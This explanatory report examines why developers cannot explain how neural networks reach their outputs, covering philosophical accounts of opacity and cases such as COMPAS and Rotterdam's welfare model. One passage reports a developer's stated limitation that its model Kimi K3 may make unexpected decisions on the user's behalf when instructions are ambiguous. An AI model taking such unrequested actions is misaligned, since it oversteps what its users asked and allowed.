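# The opacity of machine-learning systems: why developers cannot explain how their models work, and what an explanation must answer

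## What developers write and what training produces

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of its best-known products, including chatbots and image generators, are neural networks, which are very long formulas whose constants a computer has adjusted until the results were good. Developers can build such a network, run it and publish every constant in it, and still be unable to explain how it arrives at a given answer. Researchers and philosophers call this opacity. It matters in practice because people let these systems make real decisions. In *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of attempts to explain machine-learning systems, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) already listed mortgage qualification among the tasks that software had taken on.

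Without some idea of what a network consists of and which parts a person wrote, it is hard to see how developers can build a model and be unable to explain how it works.

### From input to output

The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* writes a network as a function, y = f(x; θ). The input, x, is always a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or numbers that stand for words or pieces of words in a text. The output, y, might be a score for each animal that the photograph could show. The parameters, θ, are often called weights. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every input.

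A neural network is built from neurons, also called units. The name comes from biology, but the resemblance is loose. Stanford's teaching slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* show a picture of a brain cell, then a diagram of a unit captioned "This is not in your brain". A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias, which also counts as a parameter) and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

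Units are arranged in layers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) deals with the simplest kind of network, in which every connection points from the input towards the output. The input numbers go to every unit of the first layer, each unit computes one result, and those results become the input of the next layer. This repeats until the last layer, whose results are the output. The numbers that the units compute along the way are called activations. They last for a single pass, so each new photograph produces new activations, while the parameters stay the same.

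### A network small enough to work by hand

Two switches, x1 and x2, each have the value 1 when on and 0 when off. The network should output 1 when exactly one of them is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function exclusive or, XOR for short.

A plain weighted sum cannot compute XOR. With both switches off the output must be 0, so the constant is 0. Either switch alone must bring the output to 1, so each has a weight of 1. With both switches on, the sum is then 2, but the correct output is 0. Allowing inexact outputs does not help, because the two cases that call for a 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two, as Ma (2025) explains in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter from a university course, describes XOR as the simplest function of this kind that a single-layer perceptron (an early neural network) cannot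 compute, and partly attributes the slump in funding and interest from roughly 1969 to 1986 to that finding. A network with one layer between input and output can compute XOR.

Two units are enough for that layer:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

There are only four possible inputs, so a complete record of what this network does fits in a small table.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
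|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The columns are easy to describe. h1 counts how many switches are on. h2 is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the count, minus 2 if both switches are on, so it is 1 only when exactly one switch is on.

This network has nine parameters: four weights of 1 from the switches to the two units, biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. These parameters are the same in every row of the table. The entries under h1 and h2 are activations, which change with the switches.

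Different numbers can produce the same outputs. Let h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and let the output be h1 + h2. The four outputs are again 0, 1, 1 and 0. Here one unit responds when only the first switch is on, the other responds when only the second is on, and no unit detects when both are on. Nobody could tell from the outputs alone which of the two networks was running.

### Loss and gradient descent

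A person chose the numbers above by thinking about the task. Training replaces that thinking with an automatic search, guided by a score called the loss. The loss is a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on a given example. Stein and Raidl give two common formulas. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The squared loss is the square of the difference between the right answer and the output. The search looks for numbers that make the average loss over all the training examples as small as possible.

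Gradient descent is the usual search method, and the two-switch network is small enough to show a few of its steps. Suppose eight of the nine parameters already have the values given in the table's network, but the weight on h2, call it v, is −1 when it should be −2. The network gets only the case with both switches on wrong, because h2 is 0 in the other three and v has no effect there. In that case the output is 2 + v, which is 1 instead of 0, and the squared loss is (2 + v)², also 1. The slope of the loss is how fast it changes as v changes. Calculus gives it as 2 × (2 + v), which is 2. Because the slope is positive, raising v would increase the loss, so the algorithm lowers v by a small fraction of the slope. People set that fraction, called the learning rate, in advance. If it is 0.1, v moves from −1 to −1.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. At the next step the slope is 1.6, v moves to −1.36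 and the loss drops to about 0.41. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after twenty steps v is about −1.99.

In a real run, each step moves all the parameters at once, a little way downhill. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. The procedure uses only these slopes, never a description such as "this unit detects both switches". Depending on the starting values, the same procedure on the same four examples can end near the network with the "both" detector, end near the network with the two one-sided detectors, or stall at values where the network still gets some of the four cases wrong.

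Language models are the networks inside chatbots. People don't have to supply the right answers in the first stage of training, because the text already contains them. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that the objective is to predict the next token. A token is roughly a word or part of one. The loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next in the text. Later training, partly on examples of how a chatbot should reply, shifts the model from continuing any text to continuing it as a helpful chatbot would. The finished model writes an answer by running once to produce a token, adding that token to the text, and running again.

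### What people decide

Developers make many specific choices about a network. They choose the architecture, which Stein and Raidl describe as the number of neurons, their distribution over the network and the activation function. An architecture defines a family of networks with the same structure but different parameter values, and training picks one of them. Developers also choose the loss, the training data, the rule for updating the parameters, the learning rate, the number of examples used in each update and the method for drawing the initial weights.

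One current example is Kimi K3, a language model whose developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has been fairly open about its design. The company's July announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions two new components for moving information through the network, as well as an activation function called SiTU, an update rule called Per-Head Muon and "refined training and data recipes". Engineers invented each of these, and they can explain why they wanted it and point to the code.

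Engineers do not choose a network's parameters. According to Gyges, people understand the mathematics, the training method and the objective because someone had to write them down, but their understanding stops at what gradient descent filled in. Developers do steer the result, often strongly, but without setting the parameters themselves. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers test the trained network on examples it did not meet in training, and if it does badly they adjust the settings, sometimes the architecture too, and train again. Developers usually fix a poor network by retraining it in this way, not by searching it for a wrong number as a programmer would search code for a faulty line.

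### How many numbers there are

Gilpin and colleagues use the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, which has about 50 million parameters in about 100 layers. It carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image. That is about 200 operations per parameter, because this type of network applies the same weights at many places in the image. Reading all the parameters at one per second, without a break, would take about nineteen months.

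That is a small network by the standards of 2026. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, about 56,000 times as many parameters as in Gilpin's example. The model has 896 blocks of units, known as experts, and selects 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Going through all 2.8 trillion at one per second would take close to 89,000 years. The parameters are public. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company put the complete weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 27 July 2026. A successor of about the same size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

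Some developers publish their models' exact parameter counts. The model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 31,749,975,232 parameters, and the paper shows where they are. For example, adding 32,000 entries to the model's vocabulary added 32,000 rows of 2,688 numbers to each of two tables, for a total of 2 × 32,000 × 2,688 = 172,032,000 new parameters. Anyone who knows the architecture can calculate this before training begins, because people chose the number and length of the rows, but no such calculation gives the values that end up in them.

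### Every number legible

Anyone with the disk space can open the file of Kimi K3's parameters, look up the billionth one, find its layer and see which activation it multiplies. The arithmetic is the same multiplying and adding as in the two-switch network, and a computer can repeat every step exactly. Gilpin and colleagues write that one can always give a "perfectly complete explanation" of a network by revealing all its operations and parameters, but that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret.

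For the two switches, such a listing does explain the network, because the table covers all four possible inputs and each of the two units has a role that a reader can name after a minute's thought. Both advantages soon disappear as networks grow. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten dots has 2^100 possible versions, more than 10^30, which is far too many to list in a table. When Gyges asks a language model for a poem, every word of it depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the exact contents of the parameters. He knows of no way to work out from the training code which poem will come, so he has to run the model to find out.

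Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among the limitations of its own model, Kimi K3. When an instruction is ambiguous or a small problem comes up, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The company attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. It has all 2.8 trillion of the model's parameters but doesn't name any as the cause. It advises users who want a more restrained model to give it stricter written instructions.

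Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because the weights are in plain view. "We can see it, we just don’t know what it means yet," he says in Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*.

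## What it means to call a system opaque, and to whom

A model can be opaque even when its weights are in plain view. The definition of opacity that philosophers of AI cite most often comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations, not neural networks. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* gives the 2009 wording, which says, in slightly plainer terms, that a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at t ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

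### A person, a time and the relevant elements

Under this definition nobody can call a system opaque and leave it at that. They have to add to whom, and when.

Whether a system is opaque to someone also depends on the date, because people can learn more about a program that has not changed. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes how cosmologists computed the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, compared the results, and discovered coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. Until then, both packages had been opaque to every cosmologist who used them, including those who would have called the packages well understood.

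The definition is also strict, since one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. Nearly everything on a computer is therefore opaque to nearly everyone. Greif mentions a milder version by Claus Beisbart, in which a process is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why it produces its results. This version is more useful for comparing systems, but it covers only human beings, whereas Humphreys wanted to allow for science that AI systems could follow and people could not.

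Most of the difficulty is in the word "relevant", which Humphreys did not analyse further. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) says that an element can be a step between input and output, or a momentary change in the system's state. It is relevant to a person if she knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. Taken literally, this definition would make opacity impossible, because a person would already know every element that was relevant to her. Zednik presumably means an element that she could cite if she knew it. On that reading, which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants to explain, and in what terms. An electrician might cite the magnetization of hardware, and a programmer might cite a binary string.

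Zednik and Greif both use "impossible" in a practical sense, meaning that X has limited time, money and computing power, and no realistic way around those limits. Whether deep learning is opaque in this stronger sense is a separate dispute.

### Who needs to know what

Zednik's main example is a program that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. He borrows a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018) and works out what someone in each role has to know.

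A bank teller who types a loan applicant's details into the system is an operator. She has to know that the date of birth is entered year first, and which number to pass on. Her colleague in the back office, an executor, decides whether to grant the loan and has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about him affected the decision. Earlier borrowers, whose records the developers used for training, may want to know what information the system holds about them. An examiner, such as a regulator, has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. If it has, the developers must find the internal variables that turn inputs into outputs to correct it efficiently.

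So the same program can be transparent to the teller and opaque to the engineer who built it, because the teller has a much easier question. Zednik also points out that several of these people don't need to look inside the system at all. The regulator, for example, wants to know how birthplace is related to repayment in the world, and whether the system follows that pattern.

Zednik's account is a good guide for anyone who has to write an explanation for a particular reader, but it defines opacity too broadly. It counts the teller who doesn't know the date format as someone facing an opaque system, when she only needs to look the format up in the manual. A term that covers both her problem and the engineer's will not help anyone work out why experts with full access to a network still cannot explain it.

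### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel avoids that problem by considering only the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people. She sets aside opacity that arises because a company or government conceals information, or because users lack the training to read it. These are two of the three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. Creel then distinguishes the kinds of things that skilled people might know about a program.

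Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. A person can know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out, because programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and many ways. With CLASS and CAMB, the cosmologists knew what the programs were supposed to compute, and the mistakes were in the code.

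Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and data it used. Creel's example is a balloon-borne telescope that measures faint radiation left over from the early universe. At the balloon's altitude, cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescope's electronics and corrupt its data. Someone could know the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not know why the data were wrong.

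A neural network complicates this scheme because it involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Developers have functional and structural transparency for the training algorithm. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program it themselves. Developers lack functional transparency for the trained network because they can't state the rules by which it sorts photographs or continues a text, except by giving the whole calculation.

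Whether they have structural transparency is less clear. Creel grants that someone with the weights and an input could trace the response of every neuron, at least in a smaller network, and that in this sense people do know how the code works. They still could not say how much each neuron contributed to the result. Duede and Davey take the stricter view that a trained network is opaque as an algorithm and therefore also as code. Creel would reject that inference, because she maintains that a person can have any of the three transparencies without the others. But she defines structural transparency as knowing how the code realises an algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without knowing which algorithm it is.

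Developers can get run transparency more easily than the other two kinds. They can record the machine, the software version, the input and any random numbers. But they may not have it for every run. Anyone who downloads the weights of Kimi K3 and runs them on their own computers knows things about that run that Moonshot AI, its developer, does not.

Duede and Davey compare two ways of checking the same piece of mathematics. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring regions must differ. Their computer took more than a month to work through 1,834 cases, and nobody can check all of that work by hand. The program was still functionally transparent, because it was doing what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster. They could in principle have stopped it at any moment and said which case it was on and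 how far it had got. In the hypothetical alternative, a mathematician trains a network to recognise maps that four colours can fill. The network makes no mistakes in testing and approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute. It isn't functionally transparent, because the mathematician may be able to say which case it is processing but not how it is judging that case.

### The finished network and its training

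Creel's scheme applies to any program. Other philosophers have made distinctions specifically for neural networks. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) list several of them in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* and warn that they are not equivalent.

In 2023, Anders Søgaard proposed two definitions. A network is inference-opaque if human experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. Unlike Humphreys, he specifies the person (an expert), what that person may do (inspect the network), and the questions that person must be able to answer. This removes most of the uncertainty about what is relevant.

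Florian Boge had drawn a similar line a year earlier, between how a network learns and what it has learned. Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity from learning opacity. The three pairs line up roughly like this:

| | The trained network | The training |
|---|---|---|
| Boge | what-opacity | how-opacity |
| Søgaard | inference opacity | training opacity |
| Stein and Raidl | prediction opacity | learning opacity |

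The middle column covers two different concerns. Søgaard asks why an input leads to an output, while Boge asks what the network has learned from its data. A hospital's engineers might establish that a network for reading X-rays has learned to tell one make of scanner from another, but still be unable to explain a particular patient's diagnosis because they don't know whether that distinction affected it. Stein and Raidl define prediction opacity as ignorance of which real-world patterns the learned function encodes, which is closer to Boge's concern. But they also describe it as not knowing the reasons for a prediction, which is Søgaard's concern.

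In the right-hand column, Stein and Raidl's definition is broader than Søgaard's. It covers any failure to understand how the weights change during training, including how fast training converges and what sort of solution it reaches. For example, gradient descent on the two-switch problem sometimes stalls. An engineer with a complete log could say exactly how the four examples moved each weight at each step, and so meet or nearly meet Søgaard's standard. She might still not know why some starting values lead to a stall and others don't, which Stein and Raidl would count as learning opacity.

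Boge's terms have also changed meaning as others repeated them. Greif explains how-opacity as having no insight into how a model operates, which would include how the finished network runs. Doboszewski and Elder take it to be about how the network learns. Boge, as quoted by Stein and Raidl, describes the way a network "automatically alters the instantiated function in response to data". Doboszewski and Elder's reading is better because this describes training.

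Humphreys later used his own term, "representational opacity", for deep networks. According to Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the term covers both how a network builds its model and what that model contains.

### Four hard cases

The differences between these definitions are easiest to see in systems that people would hesitate to call either opaque or clear.

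Anyone who has followed the two-switch network's four rows of arithmetic knows every element of it, so by Humphreys's definition it is transparent to that person. It is opaque to someone who has seen only the outputs, until that person reads the formulas. It is functionally and structurally transparent in Creel's sense, because a reader can state the rule (count the switches, subtract 2 if both are on) and say which unit does which part. It is also not inference-opaque.

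A network this small can still be training-opaque, even to the person who trained it. Suppose gradient descent had found the nine parameters and nobody had kept the starting values. An expert could see that the network contains a detector for "both on", but could not say why training produced that network rather than the one with two one-sided detectors.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A bank might use one to check whether an applicant's income is above a certain figure and, if it is, whether she has missed a payment. If the tree is evenly balanced and has a million end points, each application passes through only about twenty yes-or-no questions, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The bank can print these questions and answers for an applicant it has turned down, so in Zednik's terms the system is transparent to her. Whether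 it is opaque in Humphreys's sense depends on what counts as the process. The handling of one application is transparent to anyone who reads the printout, but the whole tree is opaque to everyone.

Søgaard counts a decision tree with a million branches as inference-opaque, because his definition concerns what experts can understand "in general" and no expert can keep a million branches in mind. Creel similarly holds that following a single path from start to finish has some value but doesn't replace understanding the system. If the tree is badly lopsided, even one path may be too long to follow, since reading a million questions at one per second takes more than eleven days.

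The regulator can check the tree more easily than a network because every question in it is about something with a name. She can have a computer find all the branches that mention place of birth, though she would still have to look out for questions that stand in for birthplace, such as one about home address. The tree is usually training-transparent as well, for anyone who has the data, because the standard methods choose each question by a calculation on the training records, and an analyst can repeat that calculation.

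A climate simulation can be opaque to its own developers even though it is built from known equations. As Creel explains, a climate model combines smaller models of the air, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and modellers keep adding parts. To make the parts work together, they add kludges, which are local fixes that have no theoretical justification but stop something from breaking. After enough kludges, the program may no longer carry out the algorithm that the modellers would describe, which makes the simulation functionally opaque to them. A large enough simulation is also structurally opaque, because nobody has an accurate map of how all the code interacts.

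By Humphreys's definition, the forecasting model is opaque to users and developers alike. Eric Winsberg, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, reaches the same conclusion on the different ground that modellers do not always understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures, which would be a problem even if the program were short enough to read. Doboszewski and Elder apply Winsberg's idea to simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and conclude that these are opaque as well. Søgaard's inference opacity also applies to the forecasting model if "input" means the starting conditions and "output" the forecast. Training opacity does not apply to equations that people wrote, though a later modeller may be just as unable to find out why a colleague added a fix fifteen years ago.

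Suppose the owner of a ten-line program that adds up a shopping bill encrypts it and keeps the key. The program is not opaque to the owner under any of the definitions. To everyone else, it is opaque by Humphreys's definition until they are given the key. Creel would exclude this case because the owner is simply concealing the code. Under Søgaard's definition, the answer depends on whether the expert is inspecting the encrypted text, which nobody can explain, or the original code, which any programmer can explain.

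The program seems to be *essentially* opaque to outsiders if the encryption is good and "impossible" means impossible with the time, money and computing power they have. A shopping-bill program would then be opaque in the strongest sense, ahead of many neural networks. One could reply that Humphreys's wording refers to the outsiders' nature, whereas the obstacle here is a missing key. But limits of time and money are not part of anyone's nature either, so this reply also rules out the practical reading of "impossible".

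In this report, inherent opacity means whatever remains unexplained once a person has full access to the model, its code and its data, and the skill to read them. The encrypted program has none, but the million-branch tree, the climate simulation and a large neural network all have some.

### Whether deep learning has an opacity of its own

Boge thinks that what-opacity is peculiar to deep learning. A climate modeller may lose track of how her program arrives at a forecast, but she knows what its main variables stand for, such as sea temperature or ice cover, because somebody chose them beforehand, whereas nobody chooses what a network's weights will stand for. Greif reports Boge's view as being that the problem arises where people cannot trace the features a model has learned back to the learning process.

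Søgaard disagrees, and holds that neural networks are opaque only because of properties they share with other learning methods. A big enough decision tree is inference-opaque too. Clustering programs, which sort data into groups by similarity, can produce groups that nobody named in advance and that may not match anything people have a word for.

The decision tree is a weak objection to Boge, because it shows that inference opacity is common, and he was talking about something else. Clustering is a better objection, because there too the program arrives at categories that people then have to interpret. Boge is right that systems which learn their categories differ from systems whose makers write the categories down, and that this makes a trained network harder to interpret than most simulations. But older and simpler methods also learn their categories, so Søgaard has the stronger case on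 whether deep learning is unique, at least if the claim is about a difference in kind. Deep learning could still be by far the worst instance of the problem.

Greif attributes part of the opacity to computers in general. The parts of a traditional scientific model resemble something in what it represents, but a computer imitates storms, markets and faces with the same few basic operations, which resemble none of them. Somebody has to connect these operations to the thing represented at a higher level. Programmers do much of this while writing a simulation, for example when they name a variable "sea temperature". With a trained network, people still have to make the connection after the network is finished.

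### How something open to inspection can be opaque

In a 2022 talk (*AI3SD Video*), the philosopher William McNeill observes that people know everything that goes on inside an artificial neural network, and tend to know its training data, design decisions and training method too. Yet leading designers call their own systems uninterpretable or inexplicable. McNeill takes this puzzle as a sign that there are several different things to explain, and that explaining a system by its mechanism, which often works well in neuroscience, has limits. Judging by the title of Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), an article in *Minds and Machines*, the subject still needed clarifying three years later.

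One answer, from Duede and Davey, is that the weights are available for inspection but not surveyable, meaning that a person can look up any of them but cannot take in all of them together. This is correct, but it is also true of the million-branch tree, where each branch makes sense on its own and the only difficulty is how many there are.

Knowing a network's parameters is not enough to explain it, because a single weight usually makes no sense on its own. Someone who looks up one parameter of Kimi K3 and finds, say, 0.013 is no closer to explaining anything the model writes. Zednik notes that many networks have turned out to form high-level representations, which capture abstract properties of their data but do not correspond neatly to individual parameters. If an explanation has to mention those representations, a person can know every parameter and still not know the relevant elements.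 Creel's remarks on mechanisms lead to the same conclusion. To explain something by its mechanism, a scientist has to identify its parts and how they affect one another, and a list of numbers does not show what those parts are.

The two-switch network has this problem too, but it is easy to miss in a network so small. Its file would contain two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 for the second unit, but the phrase "both switches are on" would appear nowhere in it. A reader has to work that out from the numbers, which is easy with nine parameters.

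## Opacity that comes from secrecy, organisation or lack of expertise

Few people who want to know how a program reached a decision about them ever get to examine its parameters. The owner won't show them the program, or they can't read the code, or the official they ask doesn't know and can't find anyone who does. None of these obstacles has much to do with how neural networks work, though people often blame the "black box" for them.

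### Four kinds of ignorance

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code), and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run to be useful. One of its examples is a spam filter that gives each word in an email a weight. Anyone can read the list of words and weights, but it is not a reason a person would give for calling an email spam.

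Her list does not cover organisational opacity, which is ignorance of a system that arises because knowledge of it is scattered, unrecorded or lost among the people and bodies that run it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a case without using the term. Courts in several American states use software that predicts reoffending, but no organisation monitors these tools across states, there is no standard system for reporting errors, and the states do not share performance data. A judge who wants to know how often such a tool is wrong may find that the information is scattered across many offices.

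The way to tell the four kinds apart is to ask what would remove the ignorance.

| Kind of opacity | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| Secrecy (proprietary opacity) | Disclosure |
| Technical illiteracy | Training |
| Organisational opacity | Record-keeping |
| Inherent opacity | New science |

The test works only for a particular person with a particular question. A loan applicant who wants to know which of her records the bank used needs disclosure. If her lawyer obtains the code but can't read it, he needs training or an expert witness. If the bank's new head of risk wants to know why the developers left out income data three years ago, she needs notes that they may never have made. An engineer who has all the files and wants to know how the network turned one application into a score needs a science of networks that is still incomplete. "Training" in the table means training to the level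 of today's best experts. Without that limit, all opacity would count as illiteracy, since a sufficiently brilliant reader might understand anything.

Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) uses "shallow opacity" for cases in which an institution could find a justification if it wanted to, but tells the customer only that "the system has decided". The customer usually can't tell whether the institution is withholding its reasons or has none, because it would send her the same letter in both cases.

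### Secret or open, simple or complex

Secrecy and complexity vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | COMPAS, a risk score for defendants | o3, a language model from OpenAI |
| **Open** | Public Safety Assessment, a points table | Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot AI |

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the method secret. Rost thinks that anyone with statistical training could assess it if given access, and the company's guide for practitioners supports him. The guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items, but doesn't give the weights. The items are age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with education and work. This sum has fewer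 parameters than the two-switch network, although some of the items are themselves scores built from several answers.

Wisconsin police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge, who had seen his COMPAS scores, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score because its calculation was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine a sentence and that reports containing one must carry written warnings. Rost points out that the judges could not verify the method, so they told other judges to be careful with it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes courts going further and denying defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence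 against them.

The secret COMPAS model predicted no better than much simpler ones. Dressel and Farid (2018) tested it on defendants from one Florida county, and it was right about 65 percent of the time. A standard statistical formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time. On data from the same county, Angelino and colleagues (2018) used a computer search to find a short rule of similar accuracy. The rule predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no new arrest for everyone else.

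This rule does not explain COMPAS. Two methods can each be right about two people in three and still disagree about two people in three, if their errors fall on different people. A court could replace COMPAS with the short rule and lose little or no accuracy, at least on the Florida data, but Loomis would still not know how Northpointe's program arrived at his scores.

The Public Safety Assessment, which some courts use to decide whether to release people before trial, has a published points table. For the risk that someone will miss a court date, a pending charge at the time of the offence adds 1 point and a previous conviction adds 1. One missed court date in the past two years adds 2 points, two or more add 4, and any older missed date adds 1. A defendant with a pending charge, a previous conviction and one recent missed date has 4 points out of a possible 7. He can check the sum, dispute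 the pending charge, and see that winning the dispute would lower his score to 3. The table does not show why a recent missed date is worth 2 points, and finding out requires the records from which the researchers derived the points.

Anyone can inspect the weights of Kimi K3, but most developers of open-weight models withhold at least part of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the standard definition of open-source AI requires. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium has gone further and released its model's weights, data and training code. Almost nothing about that model remains undisclosed, so if someone still can't explain its answers, secrecy isn't the reason.

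OpenAI has not published the weights of o3. Outsiders can send the model text and read its replies, but they can't look up a parameter or even find out how many there are. OpenAI's engineers can do both. If the company published everything, outsiders would have the same access as the engineers, who can't fully explain such a large network either. The access would still let researchers run experiments on the network's insides that they can't run through a chat window, as an audit described under "What information a model contains" shows.

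### The Rotterdam welfare model

Journalists have obtained a secret model at least once. From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used machine learning to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and *Wired* obtained the trained model and its training data, and published their findings in 2023.

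The model used 315 facts about each person, including the length of their last romantic relationship, whether they played sports, and a caseworker's opinion of how well they could influence others. It ran these facts through 500 decision trees and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could change one fact about an invented person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

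Disclosure revealed the inputs and how the score responded to them, which no welfare recipient could have worked out from a letter. It also settled whether the city was using language skills, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

Nobody could tell from the file whether the scores were accurate. The city knew who had committed fraud only among the people it had investigated, and it had not picked all of them at random, so nobody could say how much fraud the model missed among everyone else. The file also didn't record what caseworkers meant when they rated someone's powers of persuasion. This gap was a case of organisational opacity, which notes made at the time would have prevented.

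Some inherent opacity also remained. Each tree tests named facts, so a patient reader can follow any one of them, but a score depends on all 500 together. The effect of having children on the score can depend on age, language and dozens of other facts. The journalists tested the model on many invented people and learned reliably how it behaves, but they still had no short statement of the rule it follows.

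### How much developers disclose

Most outsiders have much less information than the journalists in Rotterdam had. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarising Stanford's yearly AI Index, reports that developers most often released notable models in 2025 through online interfaces they controlled, and that few published their training code. Companies that buy such models have to judge them mainly by how they perform.

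Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies and found an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. It was still the latest edition in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it.

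Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history, and AI21 Labs 66. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The OpenAI model assessed was o3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

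The fall from 58 exaggerates the change, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies did stop publishing information. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs did not publish the computing power used in training, which it had published in 2024. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report on themselves also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

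The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba only 26. Both companies let anyone download their models' weights but say little about how they made the models.

A high score means that a company has published what it knows. IBM, which scored 95, has disclosed a great deal about where the data for its Granite 3.3 model came from and how it trained the model, but a company could earn that score without being able to explain any of its model's answers.

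### What European law can compel

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information. A second court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the company had to give her, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for guidance.

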